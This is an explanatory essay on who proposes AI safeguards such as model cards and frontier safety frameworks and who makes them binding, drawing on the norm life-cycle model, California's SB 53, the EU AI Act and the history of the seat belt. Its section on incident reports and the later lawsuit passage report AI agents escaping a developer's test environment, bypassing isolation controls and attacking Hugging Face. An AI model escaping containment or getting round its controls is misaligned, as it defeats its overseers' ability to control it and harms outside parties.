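# Who Proposes AI Safeguards and Who Makes Them Binding: Norm Entrepreneurs and the Norm Life Cycle

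## AI safeguards and the rules that can stand behind them

An AI safeguard is a measure to reduce harm from artificial intelligence, such as publishing a model's test results before its release. Many safeguards started as suggestions from people who had no power to impose them. In January 2019 nine researchers, eight of them at Google, presented a conference paper, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018). It recommended that anyone who releases a trained machine-learning model publish a short factual document, called a model card, along with it. Less than seven years later, model cards appeared in a statute. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires companies that build the most powerful AI models to publish certain facts about each new one, which they can do in a model card.

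The researchers could only recommend the card. The legislators could require disclosure, and they accepted the researchers' card as a way to provide it. For any safeguard, we can ask who first proposed it and who made it binding or universal. A practice can become universal without a law if every important developer adopts it.

### The main safeguards

Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a one- or two-page record of what a model is for, how well it performed in tests and where it falls short. It lets prospective users judge whether the model suits their purpose. The researchers also wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people, since a good average can hide a face-recognition system's repeated failures on darker-skinned women.

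A system card describes a whole product in use, the safety tests on it and the protections around it, and is usually longer than a model card. Developers often build products from several models plus other software, and the same model can do different work in two of them. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), a report from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, includes an example from Meta in which an image classifier might help flag harmful posts in one system and recommend posts in another. The classifier's model card would not show this difference.

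A frontier safety framework is a policy that a developer publishes for its "frontier" models, the most capable ones of their time. The developer names capabilities that would be dangerous, such as expert-level help in making a biological weapon, explains how it will test for them, and commits to protections if a model has those capabilities. The aim is to decide on the response before a launch date is near. California's legislators call this a "frontier AI framework" and tie it to catastrophic risk, roughly a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

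In an outside audit, someone other than the developer does the checking, so the public need not rely on the company's word. The auditor may test the model itself or check whether the company has followed its own policy. A 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly describes a draft of SB 53 that would have required yearly audits of developers' compliance with their own safety protocols, starting in 2030. The enacted text has no such requirement. Instead, a large developer must describe its approach to third-party assessment and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer could apparently comply by disclosing that none did.

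Incident reports let a public authority respond to something that has already gone wrong and look for patterns. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Whether an event must be reported depends on how the law defines these incidents. Loss of control of a model, for example, counts if it causes death or bodily injury. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision, got out of OpenAI's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials thought the attack did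 not meet the law's reporting threshold.

### The actors

Nearly every kind of actor in this field was involved in California's SB 53. Researchers contributed through an expert working group on frontier models, whose recommendations the legislature endorsed in the law's opening findings. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill. Three campaign groups formally backed it as sponsors, listed in a State Assembly analysis as Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Anthropic, one of the developers that the law would bind, also supported it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed it, and three other business associations opposed it unless it was amended. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

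Regulators take over once a law exists. In California, the Office of Emergency Services collects incident reports and the Attorney General enforces the law in court. In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office supervises companies that provide general-purpose models, which have many uses.

Standards bodies attract less attention. They write technical specifications that companies may adopt and legislators may later cite. In the United States, the main one for AI is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk.

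An organisation can belong to several of these groups at once. Google employed most of the people who proposed the model card, and it also develops models that need one.

### From habit to enforced statute

Very different kinds of rule can back the same safeguard. Whether a company complies depends in large part on who can punish a breach.

Nobody can enforce a safeguard that developers follow only out of habit. Many developers were already publishing model cards and system cards voluntarily when NTIA surveyed the field in March 2024, and each chose its own level of detail. Meta's card for its LLaMA model listed the sources of the training data with percentages. The card for its successor, Llama 2, mentioned little more than a new mix of publicly available data. Readers could complain about the change, but Meta had broken no rule.

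A company's managers enforce its policies and can rewrite them. Outsiders can do little to make the managers follow those policies, but a company that misdescribes its own conduct may break general laws against deceiving the public. California is now trying to use such laws against OpenAI. On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public of secure test environments and robust monitoring while failing to follow its own internal policies. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public-nuisance law, and seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the competition law,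 along with court orders and the surrender of profits. OpenAI had acknowledged in August that experimental models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and said that it was strengthening its safeguards. The suit is at an early stage, so it is too soon to know how much weight a court will give to a developer's published assurances.

In a joint public commitment, several companies make the same promise, often with a government as host. In 2023, leading developers promised the White House that they would work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. These commitments were voluntary, so a company that breaks one risks embarrassment, and perhaps less sympathy when the government next considers legislation, but no fine for the breach itself.

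A technical standard describes a method or specification in enough detail that two companies can apply it in the same way. Model cards had no such standard in 2024, and NTIA found that the differences between them made models harder to compare. The body that writes a standard normally cannot fine anyone for ignoring it, but a customer may refuse to buy without a certificate, or a legislature may refer to the standard in a law. SB 53 does the latter to a limited extent, by requiring a large developer to describe how it approaches incorporating national and international standards into its framework.

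In the EU, a code of practice accompanies a law. The EU's AI Act states duties in general terms, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice spells out steps a developer can take to meet them. A document from the Council of the EU groups the code with the Commission's guidelines and templates as help in understanding and applying the rules. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act binds companies whether or not they sign, and the regulator's power to fine comes from the Act.

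A statute binds everyone within its scope, sometimes before anyone can enforce it. The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025. For the first year, the Commission had no power to enforce them, as the journalist 高 (2026) explained in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Commission gained that power on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to the legal publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

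The Office soon used its new position, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reads them as a sign of active enforcement. More than 30 providers received them, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. A request for information is far from a fine, but by the autumn a regulator could penalise providers that neglected their duties, which none could do in the spring of 2026.

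California's penalties are smaller, at up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false statement about its risks, or fails to comply with its own framework. The company still writes that framework, but the state can now punish departures from it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes this as a division of labour in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies gain the means to check it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records that New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident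 reporting.

### Norms, regularities and laws

Developers published model cards in years when nobody could punish them for not doing so. One possible reason is that they had come to believe, or knew that others believed, that a responsible developer publishes one. Political scientists call this kind of standard a norm. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the usual definition, "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". The actors in that paper are states, while here they are mostly AI developers.

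The word "appropriate" separates a norm from a regularity, which is merely something that most actors do. If every large developer launched its models on a Tuesday, a company that switched to Thursday might surprise people, but nobody would call it irresponsible. If the company instead launched a model without publishing any safety tests, outsiders called this reckless, and the company hurried to explain itself, the disapproval and the excuse would both be evidence of a norm.

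Finnemore and Sikkink look for this kind of evidence because nobody can observe a norm directly. In one of their examples, US officials explained why they felt compelled to keep using land mines in South Korea. The officials would have had no need to explain this without an emerging norm against mines, so their explanation showed that they recognised the norm.

A norm can therefore exist while important actors are breaking it, and Finnemore and Sikkink deliberately distinguish a norm's existence from changes in behaviour. For AI safeguards, this makes simple counts of documents hard to interpret. *MetaGAI* (2026), a paper on generating model cards automatically, cites a large 2024 study by Liang and colleagues, who found that the cards' sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete. The norm behind model cards may be weak, or developers may feel obliged to publish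 a card but not to fill it in. Only what people say about the gaps, and whether anyone is embarrassed by them, could help decide between these readings.

A law, unlike a norm, is made when a body with recognised authority adopts a text on a known date, and it binds even people who disagree with it. Punishment is a less reliable way to tell the two apart. People who break norms are also punished, through stigma, and the EU's duties for model providers were law throughout the year in which the Commission could not enforce them. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that international law generally operates without direct power to punish.

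Norms and laws often cover the same conduct. In SB 53, the California legislature found that major developers had voluntarily made frontier frameworks an industry best practice, but that reporting was still too uneven to protect the public. The law made the practice compulsory for large developers. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the new law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little beyond adopting a safety plan and being honest about it. Unlike a charge of illegality, a charge of embarrassing conduct has force only among people who already share some idea of how a decent developer behaves.

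Calling something a norm does not imply approval. Finnemore and Sikkink note that racial superiority and imperialism once rested on norms, since enough people thought them proper. A norm in favour of some AI safeguard could likewise take hold even if the safeguard does little good. No fixed number of believers turns an opinion into a norm, because norms vary in strength and in how many actors accept them. Finnemore and Sikkink treat the growth of agreement as a life cycle in three stages: a norm emerges, it spreads quickly once a critical mass of actors has accepted it, and people eventually follow it without debate.

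## The norm life cycle in international relations

When Finnemore and Sikkink published their model in 1998, political scientists could explain fairly well how norms keep behaviour stable, but less well how a new norm arises and replaces an old one. Finnemore and Sikkink based their model on other scholars' case studies, mostly on women's rights and the laws of war. They concluded that different actors, with different motives and methods, dominate each stage of a norm's life.

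| Stage | Main actors | Motives | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Norm entrepreneurs with organizational platforms | Altruism, empathy, commitment to an idea | Persuasion |
| Cascade | States, international organisations, networks | Legitimacy, reputation, esteem | Socialization, institutionalization, demonstration |
| Internalization | Law, professions, bureaucracy | Conformity | Habit, institutionalization |

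Socialization here means getting others to behave as members of a group are expected to. Institutionalization means building a norm into formal rules or organisations, and it appears in two rows of the table.

### Emergence

A norm entrepreneur is someone who tries to persuade others that a practice is right. The clearest example in the paper is Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker. After a life-changing experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859, Dunant campaigned for armies to regard the wounded and medical staff as neutrals. He helped found the body that became the International Committee of the Red Cross, and through it he promoted the first Geneva Convention.

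The commanders who opposed Dunant already thought it proper to treat captured doctors and medical supplies as spoils of war, to use as they liked. Dunant and his colleagues had to convince them that protecting the wounded was compatible with their war aims. Finnemore and Sikkink think every norm entrepreneur faces some version of this problem, because people always have existing ideas about appropriate conduct.

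Much therefore depends on how campaigners describe an issue, which social scientists call framing. Opponents of female genital mutilation made little progress while people called the practice "female circumcision", since many societies value male circumcision. They won more support once they called it mutilation and campaigned against it as violence against women, which tied their cause to established human rights norms. Campaigners may also deliberately break the rules of good behaviour. The British suffragettes, for example, chained themselves to fences, broke the windows of government buildings and went on hunger strike.

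Such tactics require sacrifice, and Finnemore and Sikkink find it hard to explain why people adopt them without referring to empathy, altruism or belief in an idea. But successful norm entrepreneurs also calculate carefully how to change what other people want, which Finnemore and Sikkink call "strategic social construction". They also reject the common question of whether an actor followed a norm or its own interests, since one action can do both.

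Entrepreneurs need an organisation to work from, listed in the table as the organizational platform. Dunant and his colleagues created one to promote their norm, as the founders of Greenpeace later did. Others use an existing organisation, whose other purposes affect which norms it promotes. At the World Bank, for example, many staff economists resisted norms about fighting poverty and meeting basic needs because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits. A company that promotes an AI safeguard is a platform of this second kind because it also has products to sell.

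Norm entrepreneurs usually need governments to endorse their cause. Finnemore and Sikkink mention an exception from environmental politics, where campaigners directly pressured McDonald's over its clamshell sandwich containers. This example is closer to the AI cases.

### The tipping point

The campaign for women's suffrage shows how long the first stage can last. Finnemore and Sikkink date its start to the Seneca Falls Conference in the United States in 1848. By 1930, 82 years later, about 20 countries had given women the vote, and about 48 more did so in the following 20 years.

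The best-known campaigners for women's suffrage worked in the United States (Elizabeth Cady Stanton and Susan B. Anthony) and England (Millicent Garrett Fawcett and Emmeline Pankhurst), but New Zealand, Australia and Finland gave women the vote first. The United States and the United Kingdom followed ten to twenty years later.

The sociologists Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan, who analysed the suffrage data, placed the tipping point in 1930, when both the pace of adoption and the reasons for it changed. Before then, countries adopted women's suffrage only under strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. Afterwards, countries adopted it even without such pressure, and influences from abroad mattered more. A rising count of adopters is not enough to show a tipping point in this sense, because the count would also rise if separate domestic campaigns happened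 to succeed at about the same time.

The ban on anti-personnel land mines moved much faster. By May 1997 about 60 states supported it, and in December of that year 124 joined the Ottawa treaty that put it into law.

Twenty states in 1930 and sixty in 1997 were each about a third of the states that existed at the time. From cases like these, Finnemore and Sikkink propose the tentative hypothesis that norms rarely tip before a third of states have adopted them. This is a rough minimum, and a norm that reaches it will not necessarily spread by itself.

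Which states make up that third also matters. A "critical state" is one whose absence would compromise the purpose of the norm. A country that neither made nor used land mines was not critical to a ban on them. France and Britain both produced mines, and their decision to support the treaty in mid-1997 may well have helped to set off the cascade. The same two countries had been essential to the spread of the first Geneva Convention in Europe some 130 years earlier. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela when it backed the mine ban. But not every important state has to agree. The norm against land mines spread even though the United States, which had at first supported a ban, refused to support the treaty.

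Finnemore and Sikkink admit that scholars have no theory of why norms tip and no criteria for predicting where, when or how they will. This is a serious gap in the model. Researchers can locate a tipping point from the historical record, as Ramirez and his co-authors did, but someone who announces one while adoption is still growing is guessing. The idea of critical states has a similar weakness, because an analyst who doesn't name them beforehand can easily pick them afterwards from the states that happened to join.

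### Cascade

After the tipping point, governments adopt the norm for reasons that have less to do with their own citizens' demands. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that states and campaigners work hard to bring the remaining states into line, so they find some scholars' description of the process as contagion too passive. Governments praise or censure one another, and may add sanctions or rewards. Campaign networks press states to ratify treaties and check whether they comply. Once the Red Cross had its treaty, for example, it helped states teach soldiers the new rules, collected information about violations, and publicised them to pressure the violators.

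Governments respond for three reasons, the first of which is legitimacy. A government with a bad reputation abroad loses trust and credibility there, and may also lose legitimacy at home, because citizens judge their rulers partly by what other countries say about them. The second reason is conformity, the wish to show that one belongs to the group. Finnemore and Sikkink also stress esteem, the wish of leaders to think well of themselves and have others think well of them. The evidence for conformity and esteem comes largely from psychological research on individuals, including experiments in which people said things that were plainly wrong to avoid differing from their group. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that generalising from individuals to states is difficult.

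All three motives depend on identity. Once enough states have adopted a norm, people come to expect it of any state, or of a narrower group such as liberal democracies. A government that thinks of its country as a liberal democracy then has a reason to comply even if it never found the original argument persuasive. The governments least secure about their standing should therefore be the most eager to adopt a new norm. Finnemore and Sikkink cite Amy Gurowitz's argument that Japan was more open than Germany to international norms on refugees because it was unsure of its position as a political leader.

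### Internalization

In the last stage, people follow the norm without thinking much about it. Few people now debate whether women should vote or whether armies should spare medical staff. Professional training can help bring a norm to this stage. Medical schools teach doctors to value life above all else, while armies train soldiers to sacrifice life for certain strategic goals, and both groups carry these values into the organisations that employ them. In a study of the Mediterranean clean-up, Peter Haas found that ecologists had persuaded governments to create new agencies and staff them with like-minded ecologists. The ecologists' norms then became part of the agencies' ordinary work.

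Norms can also change through repetition. People who work together on technical tasks for years may come to trust one another, and the procedures they share may gradually change what they think is right. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that changing procedures can in this way change norms without anyone planning it.

### How to recognise a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink test for a norm by asking whether those who depart from a standard feel bound to justify themselves, as in the case of land mines in South Korea. A researcher can apply this test to speeches, letters and press statements without first knowing how many actors comply, and so avoids inferring the norm from the behaviour it is meant to explain.

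The test works best in the middle of the life cycle. Before a norm emerges, nobody sees anything to excuse. After it is internalized, people may be just as silent because hardly anyone thinks of behaving differently. As an example, Finnemore and Sikkink note that *International Organization*, the journal that published their paper, had printed only one article on gender or women in its first fifty years. They suggest that scholars never submitted such work because they took it for granted that it did not belong in the journal, not that editors had been rejecting it. Silence is thus ambiguous, and a researcher needs other evidence, such as the history of earlier disputes, to interpret it.

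A state may also offer a justification without accepting the norm. *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (Sweijs and Romansky, 2024) describes states that profess a norm for the sake of their reputation without changing their conduct, and others that break a norm while presenting their behaviour as consistent with its values. Both kinds of state pass the justification test, but their words are evidence only that they expect others to care about the norm.

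### Failed norms and early laws

Finnemore and Sikkink say that norms do not inevitably complete all three stages of the life cycle, and that many emerging norms never reach a tipping point. Their most telling case is the campaign against alcohol. It was about as powerful as the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage and shared many of their organisers, so skill and organisation cannot explain why it never won over a critical mass of states when they did.

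In earlier work, Sikkink and Margaret Keck argued that norms spread best when they protect vulnerable or innocent people from bodily harm, especially where the chain from cause to injury is short, or when they demand equal opportunity under the law. This would also explain why norms against smoking grew stronger once people learned that second-hand smoke harms bystanders. Other scholars hold that clear, specific norms do better than vague ones, or that a norm benefits from resembling an established one. Richard Price doubts that a norm's content determines whether it succeeds. In his view, chemical weapons are no more terrible than many others, and their prohibition drew strength from an older ban on poison. These explanations are hard to test against each other because scholars have mostly studied norms that succeeded. Scholars of contestation add that people may keep disputing what a norm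 means after it has spread.

Finnemore and Sikkink write that in most cases a norm must enter international rules or organisations before it can reach the tipping point. Law can therefore come earlier than the diagram can suggest, although it appears in the third row of the table. Formal rules clarify what the norm requires and what counts as a breach, and they give states a procedure for responding together. After the Gulf War, for example, the existing rules on chemical and biological weapons helped governments coordinate sanctions on Iraq and an intrusive programme of inspections.

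The main cases differ in when the norm became part of international rules. Dunant's supporters had a treaty early and used it to spread their norm. With land mines, the cascade consisted of states joining the treaty in large numbers. Women's suffrage was not part of international rules when its cascade began. Latin America had a regional body, the Inter-American Commission of Women, from 1928, but suffrage spread there in much the same way as in regions without one.

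Codification, the writing of a practice into binding rules, can happen at any point in the norm life cycle and is not a stage of its own. Its date is therefore weak evidence of how widely people accept the norm. A legislature may turn a settled habit into law, or it may impose a practice that most of those affected still resist. Telling these cases apart requires looking at what the affected actors did and said before the law was passed.

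### Earlier applications to AI

Scholars have recently begun to apply the model to AI. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cited Finnemore and Sikkink's paper and listed norm entrepreneurship in AI governance as a subject for research. Later studies reach different conclusions about how far AI norms have advanced, partly because they examine different norms and set different standards for success.

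The most optimistic study is *The Rome Call and The Dynamics of Institutionalizing Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Pakpahan and Ermansyah, 2025), which follows the Rome Call through all three stages of the life cycle. The Rome Call is a statement of six ethical principles, including transparency, inclusion and accountability. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican institution, released it in 2020 with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and others. Pakpahan and Ermansyah treat the Academy, its partners and the philosopher Luciano Floridi as norm entrepreneurs. In their account, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, then helped spread the principles. They see Italian policy, the EU's AI Act and training programmes at Microsoft and IBM as signs of internalization.

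The study shows that similar principles appear in many places, but not that they came from the Rome Call. Pakpahan and Ermansyah cite a 2019 OECD report as evidence that the OECD took up the Call, but the Call appeared a year later. Their use of the AI Act as evidence of internalization is also doubtful. A statute shows that legislators have codified a norm, whereas internalization, in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, would mean that people had stopped arguing about it. Pakpahan and Ermansyah themselves report continuing resistance from companies and governments and no clear agreement on how to apply the principles.

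Feldstein (2023), in *Evaluating Europe’s Push to Enact AI Regulations*, described the EU's rule-making as an attempt to build norms that reflect its own priorities. Harrison (2024), in *International Norm Dynamics of AI Ethics*, asked whether the EU had already influenced the United States. The study compares fifteen official EU and US documents from 2018 to 2023, and seven from the OECD and a joint EU-US council. An early US executive order put innovation and national security first, but by January 2023 a US government framework for managing AI risk used much of the EU's vocabulary of "trustworthy AI" and its practice of sorting systems by risk.

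Harrison then tested four explanations for the shift, some from rival theories of how policies spread. Harrison found no sign that the EU had coerced the United States, and too little evidence that US officials had learned from European results. Harrison accepted the other two explanations, emulation (copying a policy because it seems appropriate) and competition for economic advantage. The case for competition is stronger because the US documents repeatedly present trust in AI and influence over technical standards as ways to keep the country's lead. The case for emulation rests mainly on the ethical tone of those documents, and Harrison found no official statement that the United States was following Europe because it thought Europe was right. All the US documents were non-binding, so the study found convergence in language and principles but not in law.

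Norms for military AI are less advanced. Sweijs and Romansky reviewed thirteen international initiatives, seven of them specifically military, and judged that norm development was still at an early stage. They use the life cycle but describe the process as non-linear, with many actors influencing one another at several levels. States hesitate to accept limits that might reduce their advantage over rivals. Compliance is also hard to check, because a weapon with AI may look the same as one without it, and its owner can change the software after an inspection. Land mines don't pose these inspection problems, which may be one reason to expect slower progress on military AI than the Ottawa treaty made.

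Most of this research concerns what states do or the broad principles they endorse. Model cards and frontier safety frameworks are more specific practices, and companies must be the first to adopt them. Finnemore and Sikkink did not think the pattern was limited to states. They took the term "norm cascade" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, and they noted that legal scholars had found similar processes within a single country. One of them, Lawrence Lessig, had studied how gentlemen in the American South gave up duelling.

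## Originating, adopting, promoting and codifying: four roles told apart

Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle model uses one term, norm entrepreneur, for both building a norm and campaigning for it. It places both jobs in the first stage, the "origins or emergence" of norms. The shared term causes little confusion with Henry Dunant, who did both, because it is hard to state a moral demand, such as sparing the wounded, without urging people to meet it. But an engineer can design a technical safeguard without promoting it, and a campaigner can take it up decades later.

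### Four roles and their tests

An originator is the actor that first proposes a practice in a text or drawing complete enough for a stranger to follow. The engineer who first draws the straps and marks the anchor points of a seat belt is the originator, even if a doctor had already said that cars should hold their passengers in place.

The first adopter is the actor that first uses the practice in ordinary work, not just in a trial. Originators often adopt their own proposals, but years can pass before anyone uses a proposal.

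An actor counts as a norm entrepreneur if it tries to persuade people outside its own organisation, for example through speeches, lobbying or a paid campaign. The effort need not be successful or selfless.

A codifier writes the practice into a rule that others have to follow. A legislature codifies the use of seat belts when it requires every carmaker to fit them, whereas a carmaker that tells its own factories to fit them has only adopted the practice.

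One actor can fill several roles. A legislature that invents a requirement and enacts it is both originator and codifier. If it instead copies a neighbouring state's law, it is a codifier for its own residents and another adopter among legislatures.

Political scientists who study US states have long distinguished inventing a policy from adopting one. Walker (1969), in *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States*, asked why some states adopt new policies sooner than others. Walker counted a policy as an innovation if it was "new to the states adopting it", however old it was and however many other states already had it. Walker treated invention, the creation of a workable solution to a problem, as a separate activity and did not study it.

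Walker collected the dates on which states enacted 88 programmes. For each programme, Walker measured a state's delay as the time between the first state's adoption and its own, divided by the time between the first and last adoptions. A state that acted ten years into a twenty-year spread had a delay of 0.5. A state's innovation score was 1 minus its average delay, so faster states scored higher. New York scored highest, at 0.656, and Mississippi lowest, at 0.298, although Mississippi was the first state to adopt a general sales tax. A high score is evidence that a state adopts policies early, but not that the policies originated there.

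Walker also describes an unusually clear case of copying. California passed a law on retail prices in 1931, and twenty states followed it word for word or nearly so. Ten of them reproduced two serious typographical errors. These shared errors are better evidence of copying than a general likeness between documents, because ten legislatures are unlikely to have made the same mistakes independently. After someone noticed the errors, seventeen states copied a statute from Arkansas, which had taken its text from a model by the National Association of Retail Druggists. The legislatures thus made binding a text that a trade association had drafted.

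Walker counted all adoptions equally. Oklahoma's legislature followed other states in creating a civil rights commission, then gave it only $2,500 to operate, and this counted as much as a well-funded commission elsewhere. Critics mentioned in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Which States Are Most Innovative* (2012) question whether a state deserves credit merely for adopting a policy quickly, whatever its merits. The date a law was enacted is also a poor guide to how firmly it binds anyone.

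### Grading a binding text

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), a paper from the study of treaties, grades rules on obligation, precision and delegation. Each is a matter of degree, and a rule can be high on one and low on another.

Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds those it addresses. It ranges from an unconditional duty to a text in which the parties expressly deny any intention to be bound. Many rules fall in between. The International Monetary Fund's articles, for example, require members only to "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies, and many arms control treaties let a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

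Precision is how clearly a rule states what someone must do. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is precise, while "do not drive recklessly" leaves a court to decide afterward what counts as reckless. A precise rule is not always stricter than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues point out that drivers who usually travel at 50 might slow down more for a sign saying "drive slowly" than for a limit of 55.

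Delegation is the extent to which a rule gives third parties, such as courts or agencies, authority to interpret it, apply it and settle disputes. Vague rules depend heavily on delegation. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids conspiracies "in restraint of trade", a very general phrase that courts have given meaning over many cases. Without such a body, the actors a vague rule is supposed to restrain usually interpret it themselves.

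The three grades cannot simply be added up. Abbott and colleagues give obligation the most weight and precision the least, but they warn against reading this ranking strictly. *The Concept of International Delegation* adds that precision, while a sign of high legalization, may also indicate low delegation. A detailed rule can leave the body that applies it little to decide.

Abbott and colleagues deliberately exclude from the scale how demanding a rule is and whether anyone obeys it. A non-binding declaration can have the same content as a treaty. If obedience were part of the definition, nobody could ask whether making a rule more law-like improves obedience.

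### The three-point seat belt

The seat belt has a long record in all four roles, and surveys of its use before and after the laws.

Nils Bohlin, an engineer at the Swedish carmaker Volvo, applied for a patent on a three-point belt on 29 August 1958. Vehicle belts had by then been known for over fifty years, according to the German patent office's *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*. Consumer Reports' *Anatomy of the Modern Seat Belt* lists a French system of chest and lap belts from 1903, doctors who in the 1930s urged carmakers to fit belts, and factory-fitted lap belts in Nash cars from 1949–50. Roger Griswold and Hugh DeHaven designed a combined shoulder and lap belt in the early 1950s (accounts differ on the date of their patent). Their belt buckled in the middle, according to *Who Invented Seat Belts*.

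Bohlin's belt crossed the chest and hips, and its straps met at a low anchor beside the seat. They formed a V that stayed in position under load, and the wearer could fasten them with one hand. Volvo's own history calls the design a demonstration of "geometrical perfection rather than a cutting-edge innovation". According to the Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention*, the Swedish patent office was unsure that the invention was unique, because another type of three-point belt already existed.

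Sweden's state power company, Vattenfall, has a rival claim. In the early 1950s it had about 1,500 vehicles and a rising number of travel accidents, so it asked carmakers for belts. They showed little interest, arguing that belts would frighten motorists. Two Vattenfall engineers, Bengt Odelgard and Per-Olof Weman, then developed a diagonal belt, partly by dropping cars with dummies inside from a crane. By Vattenfall's account, the company began fitting this belt in its own vehicles in 1956, some Volvo models had it as standard in 1958, and Volvo based its 1959 belt on Vattenfall's research. Volvo's history does not mention Vattenfall. Both accounts come from companies with an interest in the answer, though the abstract of *The Seat Belt*, a book on the Swedish research, also describes three-point construction as part of Vattenfall's work.

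Who counts as the originator therefore depends on how narrowly we describe the practice. Others preceded Bohlin by decades with a belt across the chest and hips, but his patent application is apparently the earliest usable statement of the V-shaped belt with a low side anchor.

The first adopter is easier to identify. Volvo made the three-point belt standard in two models on Nordic markets in 1959, and extended it to the United States and other markets in 1963. It also opened the patent to all carmakers, which removed one reason to refuse the belt. Some of the persuading came from outside the company, from Stig Lindgren, a surgeon who advised Vattenfall. He knew Volvo's president and suggested to him that Volvo fit belts. Lindgren neither designed a belt nor built a car, so on Vattenfall's account he was only a norm entrepreneur.

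In the United States, codification began with rules for carmakers. Wisconsin required seat belts in the front seats of new cars in 1961, according to AAA Northeast, a motoring club. A federal rule followed in 1968, requiring lap belts for every seat and shoulder belts in front. Neither law required anyone to wear them, and few people did. The Transportation Research Board's *Overview of NHTSA Passenger Car Campaign* puts use among US drivers at about 11% in 1979.

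Persuasion had done little to increase seat belt use. In the late 1970s, an industry group spent nearly $1 million on advertising in southeast Michigan and raised use by four or five percentage points. Ignition interlocks had a larger effect. Belt use reached 60% or above in the 1974 models that had them, but the public disliked them and Congress repealed the rule requiring them. The Australian state of Victoria made wearing a belt compulsory in 1970. The other Australian states followed, and use across the country rose from just over 20% to about 75%.

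US states began to make seat-belt use compulsory in 1984, under pressure from the federal government and from a medical coalition that had campaigned for a law in New York. On 11 July, Dole (1984), in *Statement by Secretary of Transportation Elizabeth Hanford Dole*, announced that carmakers would have to phase in automatic protection, such as air bags, by September 1989. The government would drop the requirement if states with two-thirds of the US population made belt use compulsory by April 1989. Archer (2023), in *New York State Imposes the First Mandatory Seat-Belt Law*, dates New York's law, the first in the country, to the day after Dole's announcement.

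The car industry now had a strong reason to want such laws, so it funded a campaign group, Traffic Safety Now, which the Transportation Research Board describes as the main force behind the state laws that followed New York's. The industry was acting as a norm entrepreneur for commercial reasons. Dole also filled two roles, because the same announcement included a $40 million programme, half of it privately funded, to promote belts and belt laws.

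Seat belt use in New York rose from 16% before the state's belt law took effect to 57% three months afterwards, then fell to 46% after nine months, according to *Seat Belt Use*, a report by the CDC, the US public health agency. Another CDC report shows that national use rose from 15% in early 1985 to 23% at the end of that year, so a general change in habits cannot explain New York's jump. More than thirty states had belt laws by 1987, and the Transportation Research Board reports that national use rose from 14% in 1984 to 42% in 1987.

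On the scale of Abbott and colleagues, the successive forms of the practice might grade like this:

| Decision or rule | Whom it binds | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo fits belts, 1959 | Nobody outside Volvo | None | High | None |
| Federal fitting rule, 1968 | Makers of new cars | High | High | High, to a federal agency |
| State wearing law, primary enforcement | People in cars | High | High | High, since police can stop a car for this alone |
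| State wearing law, secondary enforcement | People in cars | High | High | Lower, since police need another reason to stop the car |

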